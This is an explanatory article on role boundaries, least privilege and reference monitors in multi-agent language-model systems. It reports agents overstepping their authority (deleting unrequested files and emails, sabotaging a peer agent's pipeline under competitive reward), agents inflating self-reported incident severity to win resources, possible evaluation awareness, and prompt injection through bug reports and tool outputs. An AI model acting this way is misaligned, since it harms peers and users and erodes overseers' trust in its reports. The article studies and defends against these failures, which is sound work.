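# Role boundaries and isolation in multi-agent language-model systems

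## Agents, roles and the kinds of boundary between them

A multi-agent language-model system is a group of AI agents that work on one task or share the same files, databases and computers. Each agent usually has a role, such as writing code or checking it, and the system's operators restrict what each agent may read, change or run. These restrictions are the boundaries between agents. Some exist only as sentences in an agent's instructions, while others are software that blocks an action regardless of the instructions. Many of the ideas behind these boundaries date from computer security research in the 1970s, when users with different clearances had begun to share one machine.

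### Agents, harnesses and orchestrators

A language model by itself turns text into more text. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act as well as answer. A tool is a program that the model can request by name, for example to edit a file or query a database. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop. The software waits for a request, then assembles the text the model will read: standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, notes from earlier sessions and the request itself. The model produces an output. If the output contains a tool request, the software runs the tool and appends the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and produces another output. The loop continues until the task ends or it reaches its maximum number of steps. The model's context is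 the text it can read when it chooses a step.

The software around the model is called the harness. In *Harness Engineering*, a study of the source code of eleven harnesses, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) equate an agent with a model plus a harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) reports that the documentation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, makes the same distinction, describing Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. Usage is still unsettled. Some authors reserve the word "scaffold" for whatever the software assembles before the model runs, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that harnesses keep rebuilding that material during a run, so the distinction is hard to maintain.

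The harness can enforce boundaries because the model never accesses files or databases directly. The model produces a request, and ordinary code can refuse it before the harness carries it out. The harness also controls what the model sees. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists this among the harness's functions, along with controlling which tools the model may call, where the system stores its state and when a run may stop.

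An orchestrator splits a task, assigns the parts and collects the results. It can be an agent or a plain program. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a central orchestrator whose specialised delegates generally cannot see the whole task, so a mistake in dividing the work affects all of them. They also describe groups with no orchestrator, such as a swarm whose members talk freely to one another, or departmental agents for personnel, finance and computing that coordinate only when their work overlaps.

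Developers mostly split work among agents to improve performance. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, guidance from January 2026, gives three reasons. First, separate agents keep irrelevant material out of one another's contexts. A customer-support agent, for example, can receive a summary of 50 to 100 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) instead of an order history of more than 2,000. Second, several agents can search in parallel and cover more ground. Third, an agent with a few relevant tools chooses among them more reliably than one with twenty or more. However, in Anthropic's testing, multi-agent versions typically used three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, and some teams found that their systems lost context at every handoff. None of the three reasons is about safety, and splitting the work does not by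 itself make a system safe. Reid and colleagues warn that agents that are safe individually can still form an unsafe group, because agents build on one another's errors.

### Four agents and one repository

Suppose a company runs four agents on its billing software. The planner reads bug reports and writes tasks, the coder changes the code, the reviewer approves or rejects each change, and the release agent deploys approved changes. All four share one repository, which stores the code and its history. The company also has two databases. The staging database holds invented customer records for testing, and the production database holds the real records used to bill customers. An ordinary program acts as the orchestrator, and several tasks can be in progress at once.

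Research systems have used similar divisions. MetaGPT, which Barbaste and colleagues mention, has a product manager, an architect and an engineer. Anthropic considers dividing work this way often counterproductive, because the agent that writes the tests lacks the context that the agent that wrote the feature had. But the division makes the boundaries easy to see, because each agent has different needs.

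### Five kinds of boundary

The simplest boundary is an instruction. The coder's prompt might tell it to change only the files in the invoices folder and to leave the production database alone. Without this instruction, the coder may rewrite untidy code in a neighbouring folder, since nothing in its context marks that folder as another agent's job. The instruction gives much weaker protection against hostile text. Suppose a stranger files a bug report that ends with an order to empty the customer table, and the planner copies the report into the coder's task. The coder's model receives the order and the rule in the same context and may follow the order. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Pirch and colleagues regard the instruction files of the agents they studied as suggestions, which later context can override.

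A permission is what the software will let an agent do. If the coder's database password works only on staging, the production database rejects it and the attempt to empty the production table fails. The release agent is harder to restrict because its job is to change production. It must hold a password that works there, and that password also allows a faulty change that overwrites every customer's address.

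The company can also limit what each agent reads. It might give the reviewer the changed lines and the test results but not the coder's working notes. If the coder wrote in those notes that a failing test had nothing to do with the change, the reviewer doesn't see that claim and has to assess the failure independently. But the reviewer must read the changed lines, so this limit doesn't keep out false claims within them, such as a comment saying that the security team has already approved the change.

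Other rules settle when an agent may write. Suppose the planner and the coder both open and edit the file that describes the database's tables, and the planner saves last. The planner's copy lacks the coder's edit, so saving it erases that edit without an error message. A single-writer rule prevents this loss by allowing only the coder to change the file and requiring the planner to send the coder its requests. The rule doesn't prevent mistakes in the coder's own edits, because it governs only the order of writes.

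The last kind of boundary is the place where an agent runs. A sandbox is a restricted computing environment, for instance one with its own copy of the files and no network route to production. If the coder mistypes a command and deletes everything it can reach, the company loses only a disposable copy. A fault in the program the coder submits can still reach production if the reviewer misses it, because the release agent runs the program there, outside any sandbox. Many agents have no sandbox. Of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined in July 2026, five had no built-in sandbox, although one of the five accepts one as an add-on. Claude Code had one that users must switch on.

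### Stated and enforced boundaries

A boundary is stated if it exists only as text that the model reads, and enforced if software outside the model blocks the action regardless of what the model produces. Instructions are always stated and permissions are always enforced, but limits on reading, writing and place can be either. For example, "Do not open the payroll folder" states a limit on reading, and a harness that cannot open the folder for the coder enforces it.

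The difference matters because a model follows rules with some probability, which depends on what else is in its context. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, leaving 1% that an attacker can exploit. Even without an attacker, a 1% chance of a breach at each of 100 independent steps gives about a 63% chance of at least one breach. The paper also says that nobody can prove that a language model will always apply a policy, whereas engineers can sometimes prove this of ordinary code.

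Enforcement works only for rules that a program can check. A developer can write a prompt asking for a change that won't annoy customers, but no program can test whether the change meets that request. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the same difficulty in agents that operate a web browser. Rules about single clicks and keystrokes are too brittle to be useful, and rules about the purpose of the clicks may be too vague for software to check. Even so, Barbaste and colleagues found that developers were moving behavioural policy from prompt text to configuration when they compared April and July 2026 versions of the same harnesses. Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, combines fixed rules and a sandbox with a second language model that reviews requests for approval. The harness can enforce the second model's verdict, but that verdict is still a model's output.

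*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, is the classic account of what enforcement requires. Its central idea is the reference monitor, a program that checks every attempt to use data, programs or devices against a list of what each user may do. The monitor must be protected from tampering, the system must invoke it every time, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. GCOS III, an operating system of the period, failed all three requirements. Testers had defeated its security in a number of trial attacks. It suspended its memory checks whenever its supervisor program acted for a user, and with its supporting software it ran to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to examine. A large language model fails the size requirement by a far wider margin, which is a reason to keep the monitor outside it. That is not enough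 if the agent can still reach the monitor. In the four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that handled incoming text.

Anderson represented the monitor's list as a matrix, with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. For the billing company it might look like this:

| | Repository | Staging database | Production database |
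|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | read | none | none |
| Coder | read; write to its own branch | read and write | none |
| Reviewer | read; comment | none | none |
| Release agent | read; merge approved changes | run approved changes | run approved changes |

The principle of least privilege is the usual guide to what belongs in the cells. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines it as the rule that every program and every user should have only the privileges that their job requires. The principle limits the damage from an accident or error. It also means that after a privilege has been misused, only the programs that held it need an audit. A companion principle denies access by default, so a forgotten cell grants none. Another requires two keys for a sensitive action, and the company follows it by requiring the reviewer's approval before the release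 agent acts. This offers less protection if both agents run on similar models, which, as Reid and colleagues explain, tend to fail on the same inputs.

Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs because an agent's job changes with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a website for managing code. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. Nobody knew this before the request arrived, and a follow-up request to summarise the issue calls for different privileges. A company that sets permissions by role, as in the matrix, will therefore often grant more than a task requires.

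### Isolation, and where it first fails

Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines complete isolation as a separation through which no information or control can flow. Four agents that hand work to one another cannot be completely isolated, so for them isolation means that one agent cannot read or affect what belongs to another except through approved channels. Operating systems have long provided such isolation for ordinary programs, which keep separate memories and exchange results through explicit connections. Pirch and colleagues found no equivalent inside the four agents they tested. Every tool's output went into one shared context, where it could influence the use of the next tool.

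*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to classify agent failures. The survey covers work available up to June 2026 and distinguishes five boundaries.

| Boundary in the survey | What should hold there | A failure at the billing company |
|---|---|---|
| User–agent | A user's text remains a request | An employee's message overrides the planner's standing instructions |
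| Agent–tool | Tools add abilities without steering decisions | The coder obeys an order hidden in a testing tool's output |
| Agent–execution | Software can check a decision before it takes effect | The harness runs a script by the coder that reads stored passwords |
| Agent–agent | A message from another agent carries limited authority | The release agent accepts the coder's assurance as an approval |
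| System–environment | Outside content remains an observation | The planner obeys an order in a public bug report |

Each interface has a contract specifying the trust, authority, capability and state that may pass through it, which Jing and colleagues write as Γ = (T, A, C, S). Crossing an interface is a violation only when something crosses with more than the contract allows, as when a bug report acquires the authority of an instruction. Failures often spread from one interface to the next, so the survey classifies each failure by the earliest interface whose contract broke. The poisoned bug report counts as a system–environment failure because that contract breaks first, when the planner obeys the report. The agent–agent contract then breaks when the coder accepts the planner's task without question, and the agent–execution contract breaks when the harness runs the command unchecked.

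Jing and colleagues acknowledge that this sorting takes judgement, since many attacks touch several interfaces. They also find that tests of attacks through user messages and outside content are relatively mature, while work on isolation between agents is less systematic.

The survey's five boundaries are places where a failure can begin. The five around the coder are controls that the company can set, and a single control may act at several of those places or long after the failure began. For example, a password that works only on staging doesn't stop the planner from obeying the bug report, but it protects the production database three steps later. The survey's scheme has no separate category for instructions, because they can address conduct at any interface. It also has none for the single-writer rule. The survey treats shared memory mainly as something an attacker can poison, but the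 planner and the coder can destroy each other's edits without an attacker, even when every message between them is in order.

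## Roles and scopes stated in instructions

An agent's role usually starts as a few sentences in its prompt. Those sentences set its delegated scope, meaning the actions and resources assigned to it. The scope is often narrower than the agent's permissions. The billing company's coder, for instance, can write to every folder in its branch, but its instructions cover only the invoices folder.

### What a written role contains

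A vague role for the release agent might read: "You are the release agent. Get finished work into production quickly and keep billing running." Suppose a release is waiting for the shared build machine while the coder runs a long test on it, and the release agent's account can cancel any job there. Cancelling the test would help the agent follow the instruction to be quick, and nothing in the role forbids it. The role also doesn't define "finished", so the agent may deploy a change that the coder has completed but the reviewer hasn't approved.

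A usable role is longer and more specific:

| Part | Text for the release agent |
|---|---|
| Task | Deploy each change that the reviewer has approved, one at a time, first to staging and then to production. |
| Resources owned | The release queue and your own deployment jobs. You may merge approved changes into the main branch. |
| Expected output | For each change: its number, the staging test results, the time of deployment, and whether it succeeded or you restored the previous version. |
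| Off limits | Editing code, approving changes, and cancelling or restarting another agent's jobs, even when they delay a release. |
| When to stop or ask | After one failed deployment, restore the previous version, stop and report. Ask the operator before any step that deletes production data. If you can't tell which version the reviewer approved, ask the reviewer. |

Most of these parts appear in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a 2025 account of a product in which a lead agent divides a question among subagents. The lead agent gives each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. Without detailed descriptions, the subagents duplicated one another's work or left gaps. Lecture slides from UT Austin add a budget and a stopping rule. In their example, an agent must find out why a schedule file is out of date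 and return the cause, the line of code that proves it, and one minimal fix. It may not edit anything and must stop after one testable cause or twelve minutes.

The resources need exact names. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested coding agents on harmless but incomplete instructions for operating software systems. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agents overstepped far more often than they completed the task safely. They acted on the wrong object mainly because the target was unclear, and signs that a mistake would do wide damage had surprisingly little effect on whether they went ahead. For the release agent, "change 212" is therefore a safer target than "the latest change".

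In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing the written statement of what the user had authorised. Without it, the share of Claude Code's runs with out-of-scope actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1% on matched tasks. The increase was between 11.9 and 17.2 percentage points on every underlying model they compared. Typical out-of-scope actions were deleting unrelated files and rewriting settings the user had never mentioned. Qu and colleagues conclude that agents were matching their behaviour to the statement's wording instead of inferring the limits from the task. If so, a written scope is useful, but an agent may not extend it sensibly to a resource its author left out.

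The rule about asking needs similar care, because an agent can lack either a fact or permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) separates the two in 156 short scenarios. An agent needs a fact if it doesn't know which of two files the user means, and may need permission if it knows which file to delete but the deletion would be permanent. Pochampally first asked ten models whether to proceed with a proposed action, then had them carry out a subset of the same tasks with simulated tools. Every model stopped to ask less often when acting than when judging, and for one the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. But when Pochampally gave three of the models an explicit policy that settled each case, they followed it with 97.3% to 100% balanced accuracy, a score that weights each type of answer equally. An instruction to ask before deleting production data should therefore work better than one to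 use good judgement.

### Role failures in recorded runs

Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied how teams of agents with written roles fail. To build their taxonomy of these failures, called MAST, experts first read about 150 records of runs and grouped the failures they saw. Three annotators then independently labelled a much smaller set of runs, 19 in the published data, over several rounds. The researchers revised the categories between rounds, reducing them from 18 to 14. Finally, a language model applied the 14 categories to 1,642 runs of seven systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, which both imitate a software company.

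Disobeying a role made up only 1.5% of the failures. MAST groups it under specification, along with repeated steps (15.7%), failing to recognise when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the requirements of the task (11.8%) and lost conversation history (2.8%). Together, these five made up 44.2% of the failures. Failing to ask for clarification, which MAST places in another group, made up a further 6.8%.

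The 1.5% is a share of all failures, so it doesn't measure how often agents leave their roles when they have the chance. The teams in these runs were also cooperating on programs and mathematics problems, where an agent had little to gain from a colleague's resources, and they used older models such as GPT-4o. The figures are more informative about the other parts of a written role. Failures to stop, which a job title does nothing to prevent, were about eight times as common as disobeyed roles.

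MAST also reflects one kind of system, in which agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points this out and presents a newer taxonomy for agents that keep private information. Some MAST categories, such as lost conversation history, don't arise when each agent has its own context. The newer taxonomy adds others, including "environment probing", which it treats as a sharper version of disobeying a role.

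### Permitted actions and delegated actions

In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) gave agents a reason to leave their roles and recorded whether they acted on a peer agent's resources. Kanchi defines P as the set of actions that the harness permits and D as the subset of P that the instructions assign. A delegated-scope violation is a state-changing action in P \ D, meaning one that the harness permits but the instructions do not assign.

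At the billing company, cancelling the coder's test is in P \ D for the release agent, and it counts as a violation because it stops the test. Reading the test's log may also be outside the release agent's assignment, but it doesn't count because it changes nothing. An attempt that the software blocks doesn't count either, since the action was never in P. Kanchi's detector applies this definition with ordinary code. It checks whether the software permitted the action, whether the record of assignments lists a different owner, and whether the owner's resource changed, without inferring the agent's intent.

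Kanchi treats the gap between P and D as a normal result of granting permissions by role while assignments change by the hour. For example, an engineer with production access who restarts another team's service without being asked has made an unauthorised change, even though the software allowed it.

The main experiment simulates a platform for releasing software. Two agents run on the same model in separate contexts. Each owns one pipeline, a sequence of jobs that must pass before round 12. Both pipelines need machines from the same pool, which serves requests in order of arrival. Each agent learns which pipeline it owns from a written record, but its account lets it cancel or restart jobs in either one. Cancelling a job in the peer's pipeline cuts the peer's score from 100 to 0. In simulations of optimal play, an agent can finish its own release by round 9 or 10 without touching the other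 pipeline.

The reward can make the peer's failure valuable:

R_i(λ) = (1 − λ)S_i + λ(50 + (S_i − S_j)/2)

Here S_i is the agent's own score, S_j is its peer's, and λ sets how much of the reward depends on comparing them. Suppose an agent is going to score 0 while its peer scores 100. At λ = 1, its reward is 50 + (0 − 100)/2 = 0. If it cancels one of the peer's jobs, both agents score 0 and its reward rises to 50 + (0 − 0)/2 = 50. At λ = 0, its reward is just its own score, so the sabotage gains it nothing. In general, the sabotage raises the failing agent's reward by 50λ, even though the formula contains no instruction to interfere.

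### What made agents cross

Kanchi used a 2×2×2 design that varied whether the reward was independent or competitive, whether the list of candidate actions shown to the agent included the action against the peer, and whether the prompt stated that action's payoff. Kanchi ran 52 episodes in each of the eight conditions for each of three models, GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The tool for acting on the peer's pipeline stayed available throughout, even when the list didn't mention it. The table shows how many of the 52 episodes contained a crossing, Kanchi's shorter name for a violation against the peer.

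| Reward | Action against the peer | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | unlisted, payoff stated or not | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | listed, payoff not stated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | listed, payoff stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | unlisted, payoff stated or not | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Competitive | listed, payoff not stated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | listed, payoff stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

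Across 624 episodes with the three models, no agent crossed when the action was unlisted. When the action was listed and its payoff stated, agents under competition crossed in 18, 52 and 48 of 52 episodes, depending on the model. Competition without a stated payoff clearly increased crossings only for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increases for GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 were smaller and could be due to chance after Kanchi's correction for the number of comparisons. Stating the payoff under competition significantly increased crossings for all three models.

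The agents' written reasoning fits this pattern. In 347 of 396 crossings on the release platform, the agent mentioned the reward formula or its standing relative to the peer at the step where it crossed. In 196, it wrote out the arithmetic.

All of these agents had a written record of who owned what, yet under the strongest pressure Claude Sonnet 4.5 crossed the ownership boundary in every episode. This is much worse than the near-perfect obedience to explicit rules that Pochampally found, and the reward is one likely reason. The experiment didn't vary the wording of the assignment record, so we can't tell whether an explicit ban on touching the peer's pipeline would have prevented more crossings than a statement of ownership.

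The result also means that the list of candidate actions affects safety. A developer might extend the list to make agents more efficient, and no permission log would record the change. Kanchi warns that an insider could use the list to provoke sabotage that would appear in the logs as the agent's alone. The study advises against showing agents actions on a peer's resources together with their payoffs, and against rewarding agents for their standing relative to one another. Leaving an action off the list is still weak protection, because the agent still has access to the tool.

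GLM-5's zero counts in two of the unlisted conditions may partly reflect failures to respond, since it returned empty text in 28% to 35% of its calls there. In an earlier trial with a simulated queue of security incidents, six models faced similar choices, with ten episodes in each condition. Listing the action and stating its effect again raised the counts for most models. Kanchi writes that no model crossed in this trial when the action was absent, but the study's table shows that GLM-5 crossed once in ten episodes. Only the release platform trial therefore had no crossings by any model when the action was absent.

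It's also uncertain whether the agents had a workable alternative to crossing. The lawful route exists in simulation, but the agent that started behind did not complete its own release in any of the 1,247 episodes that Kanchi counted.

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, crossed in 0 of 100 episodes. Each had only ten episodes in the version of the incident queue that listed the action with its effect, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each crossed in nine of ten. Zero in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26% for each model. The other episodes came from the release platform and from easier versions of the queue, including 20 in which the list left out the action.

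The newer models often named the sabotage in their reasoning and rejected it. About 88% of their refusals cited harm or fairness, and about 28% cited ownership or scope, with some citing both. This is only partly reassuring for an operator who relies on written roles, because a model that stays within its role to avoid hurting someone has less reason to do so when an action outside its scope looks harmless or helpful. Kanchi also reports possible evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 5.5, so it may have behaved well because it recognised a test. GPT-6 Astra also never crossed a role boundary in the incident queue, but it returned no text on more than 90% of calls, so this result is not evidence of restraint.

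### Two defences, and the harm they missed

Kanchi then used a redesigned incident queue to test whether software could stop the crossings. Each of two agents owns one incident and must resolve it before a deadline. To do so, they compete for an escalation slot. The slot goes to the incident with the higher severity rating, even if the other incident already holds it. The schedule leaves enough time to resolve both incidents with two rounds to spare, so any missed deadline is avoidable.

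One defence was a reference monitor, which refused any action on a resource that wasn't assigned to the caller in the record of assignments. The other was a judge, a smaller language model that read the caller's name, the proposed action and the record, then allowed or denied the action. Kanchi ran 40 episodes for each model under each arrangement. In each cell, the first number is the number of episodes with a crossing, and the second is the number in which the peer missed its deadline.

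| Arrangement | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3 / 0 | 27 / 15 | 24 / 14 |
| Reference monitor | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Model judge | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |

The monitor had zero crossings by construction, because it refuses exactly the actions that the detector counts. The judge could have made mistakes, but it missed no crossing and blocked no legitimate action under the study's main definition. However, it made 10 to 30 extra model calls per episode, at a median of 0.82 seconds each, while the monitor needed none.

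The fall in missed deadlines is more informative, because blocking the crossings could have just moved the loss from one agent to the other. With the monitor, both agents resolved their incidents in all 40 episodes for every model. Without a defence, both succeeded in 16 of 40 episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21 of 40 with DeepSeek V3.2.

Neither defence stopped an agent from misreporting its own incident. An agent can rate its incident above the warranted severity, the rating that the facts justify, and push the peer out of the slot. The monitor compares the target of an action with the caller's assignment. Here the target is the caller's own incident, so the action lies in D and passes. To refuse it, the monitor would need the incident's warranted severity, which the record of assignments doesn't contain.

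The judge could have detected the exaggeration, but in practice it also based its decisions on which resources an action named. In a small side test, it blocked a constructed action that would have helped the peer, because the action named the peer's incident. Kanchi counted two misreports by GLM-5 and one by DeepSeek V3.2 under the monitor, and two by Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the judge. One of these misreports caused the only missed deadline in the table. The numbers are small because the schedule had slack, and the same lie could do more damage on a tighter schedule.

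The billing company could face this problem even if no agent crosses into another's role. If urgent fixes go to the front of the release queue and the coder labels its own changes, the coder can mark a routine change as urgent and delay everyone else. The coder owns the label, so this breaks no ownership rule. Kanchi recommends pairing scope enforcement with checks on what agents report about themselves.

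The defences' task was also made easier by a complete, accurate, machine-readable record of who owned each resource. A company whose assignments change every hour would have to keep such a record current, and some of its resources would have disputed or shared owners. Kanchi accepts that the clean record makes the blocking result a lower bound on the difficulty. Both settings were simulated and had exactly two agents, so the study can't show whether two agents would combine against a third. The evaluation used one judge with one prompt, and no agent tried to word its actions to get past the judge. Technical faults interrupted 50 episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the software deleted their partial logs before retrying. Kanchi thinks this may have caused a slight undercount of crossings in episodes without a defence.

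### How often agents exceed their authority

Kanchi's experiment was built to find causes, and its counts depend on the pressures included in its design. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AuthorizationBench, which measures how often single agents exceed what a user has asked of them. In the paper's opening example, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete. The agent makes the suggestions but has already deleted some promotional messages. The user loses nothing important, but never authorised the deletions.

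Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases of agents overstepping and expanded them into 286 tasks. Each task has an authorisation contract A = (I, C, O), where I is the user's instruction, C lists what counts as completing the task, and O lists the unauthorised actions. As in Kanchi's study, the software doesn't block those actions, and every task can be completed without them. But an action doesn't have to change anything to be listed in O, so O can include sending private information to the wrong person. A language model judges whether a listed action occurred, and a human annotator agreed with it on 97 of 100 runs.

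The researchers ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses. Agents acted outside their authorisation in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's harness, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3 at high effort in the same harness. The rate was nearly the same among completed runs, at 19.1%, so finishing the task did not indicate that an agent had stayed within its authorisation.

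The tasks were derived from cases in which agents had already overstepped, and each one applies some pressure to do so again. Zhang and colleagues therefore generalize too broadly when they interpret the overall rate as one overstepped task in every five that a user delegates. However, the judge looked only for the actions listed in each contract and would have missed any others. Repeated runs also exposed more violations. When the researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration, agents overstepped at least once in 24.3% of the agent-task pairs.

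More reasoning didn't help overall. The average rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9% with more reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%.

The benchmark also helps test the reasons that the newer models in Kanchi's study gave for refusing. If models stay in scope mainly to avoid harm, they should overstep more often when the action is harmless. Zhang and colleagues compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the unauthorised action did direct harm. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs where it did and 20.8% of runs where it did not. The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance, and only Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a significant difference individually. The benchmark did not test the models that refused in Kanchi's study, so the two findings can both be true. Still, it gives little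 support to the idea that concern about harm can substitute for respect for scope.

In 87 other pairs, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5%) than when they encountered text planted to mislead them (17.6%). The ordinary pressures included a vague instruction, an urgent item next to the assigned ones, and a permitted procedure that took more steps than a forbidden shortcut. The release agent faces the last of these whenever the coder's test holds up a deployment.

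Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often, in 14.0% of runs against 21.6% for the rest. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that in tests by Qu and colleagues, OpenHands, which asks before continuing, also took fewer unrequested actions than products that proceed by default. In AuthorizationBench, OpenHands overstepped only slightly less often than the other two harnesses, at 18.1% against just under 20%, but there its agents consulted the user about as often as the others did.

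None of this proves that asking the user prevents violations. In 214 of the 313 runs that contained both a violation and a question to the user, the first question came after the first violation. The simulated user also always replied and was instructed to refuse any forbidden action that an agent proposed, whereas a real user may be unavailable or may agree because of how the agent words the request.

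## Permissions enforced outside the model

An agent that decides for itself when to ask for permission may ask too late or describe the action misleadingly. Software can instead decide when to ask and how to describe the action. A reference monitor can compare each proposed action with the agent's assignment and hold the action until a person approves or rejects it.

### One tool call, step by step

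In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) divide a tool call into three phases. The model proposes an action from a fixed list of types. A checker that contains no language model then allows or denies the action. If it is allowed, a trusted adapter turns the proposal into the real command, so the model never writes the command that reaches a privileged tool.

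Suppose the coder asks to clear the test invoices from the staging database. The monitor looks up the coder's grant, the record of what it may do for its current task, and works through the request:

```
check(connection, tool, target, arguments):
    caller = identity attached to connection
    grant  = record of caller's scope for its current task
    if grant is missing, expired or revoked:      refuse
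    if (tool, target) is not in grant:            refuse
    if arguments exceed the limits in grant:      refuse
    if grant requires approval for this action:
        show a person the tool, target and arguments
        if the person declines or is silent:      refuse
        if someone has since revoked grant:       refuse
    log the decision and run exactly this call
```

The system takes an agent's identity from its connection because an agent can write anything in its output. If the coder sends a request that begins "this is the release agent", the request still arrives over the coder's connection. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026), by two employees of a company that sells such controls, reports attacks on a monitor of this kind using stolen credentials. Each credential worked only for the agent that had received it, so the stolen copies failed except in a test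 where the attacker could also present the victim's identity. The procedure is therefore only as strong as the system's way of authenticating agents.

Tool-call arguments need their own check, as Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed using a simulated smart home in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. They tested CaMeL, a defence in which one model fixes the order of tool calls from the user's request alone. The owner asked the agent to give door access to a daughter whose ID was in a recent message. An attacker had added text to the message that supplied a different ID. The agent made exactly the planned calls in the planned order, but gave the attacker access.

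The person who approves an action should see the call that will run, since the agent's description of it may be wrong. The monitor checks the grant again after approval because someone may have cancelled the task while the request was waiting.

Bhattarai and Vu prove that if the checker is correct and every call passes through it, no output from the model can cause a denied action. The proof follows almost directly from the design, but the second condition is the harder one to meet. If the coder has a general command line, one permitted call can start a script that opens its own connections. The checker inspects only the call, so the sandbox and network restrictions have to contain the script.

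### Passing authority down a chain

When one agent gives work to another, the receiver needs some authority to do it. A safe rule gives the receiver only the rights that meet three conditions: the sender may pass them on, the receiver's role allows them, and the task covers them.

A = S ∩ R ∩ T

Suppose an engineer asks the planner to get an invoice rounding error fixed as change 212. The engineer's grant covers reading the repository, editing the invoices folder, using the staging database and deploying change 212. The planner may pass on all four rights, but its own role lets it use only the first. While writing the coder's task, the planner follows an instruction hidden in a bug report and also asks the coder to edit the tax folder and deploy the change.

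| Right | Planner may pass on (S) | Coder's role (R) | Coder's task (T) | Coder receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the repository | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Edit the invoices folder | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Edit the tax folder | no | yes | yes | no |
| Use the staging database | yes | yes | no | no |
| Deploy change 212 | yes | no | yes | no |

Each of the three sets of permissions excludes a right that the other two would allow. The engineer never granted access to the tax folder, the coder's role excludes deployment, and the task doesn't mention the database.

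The release agent's task is to run change 212 on staging and then deploy it. Once the reviewer has approved the change, the release agent's role covers it, and a request from the planner gives:

{read, edit invoices, staging, deploy 212} ∩ {read, staging, deploy 212} ∩ {read, staging, deploy 212} = {read, staging, deploy 212}

If the coder sends the same task, S shrinks to the coder's own {read, edit invoices}, and the release agent receives only {read}. The coder therefore can't get its work into production by writing a convincing message. The right to use a permission must also be separate from the right to pass it on, because if the planner could pass on only what it can use itself, the coder couldn't edit any files.

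Two designs from late 2026 enforce this narrowing with software. In *AgentCap* (2026), each sender signs the grant it passes on. The checker works back from the last grant to the original, and at every step it verifies the signature, confirms that the grant is no wider than its parent and checks whether it has been revoked. It never relies on stored results from earlier checks. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) likewise extends a revocation to every grant derived from the revoked one. Otherwise, a queued agent could still act after someone had cancelled the task that created it.

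### What a shared credential does

The intersection requires the systems that hold the data to tell agents apart. Suppose the billing company saves effort by giving all four agents the same service account. The account has to work for every job, so its permissions are the union of the roles:

R(planner) ∪ R(coder) ∪ R(reviewer) ∪ R(release agent)

The production database receives the same account name from every agent, so it can't apply the coder's narrower permissions. The coder can then deploy to production even when its task is only to correct a spelling mistake.

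Dantuluri and Sundi simulated 2,000 random delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. When the first agent passed along a broad credential unchanged, a compromised sub-agent could take all 8,100 actions. When the monitor narrowed each grant, the sub-agent could take 1.5 on average. The results illustrate that the reach of a shared credential grows with every system connected to it, while the reach of a narrowed one depends on the task. The ratio isn't an estimate for any real company, because the simulation assumed both the broad credential and the small tasks.

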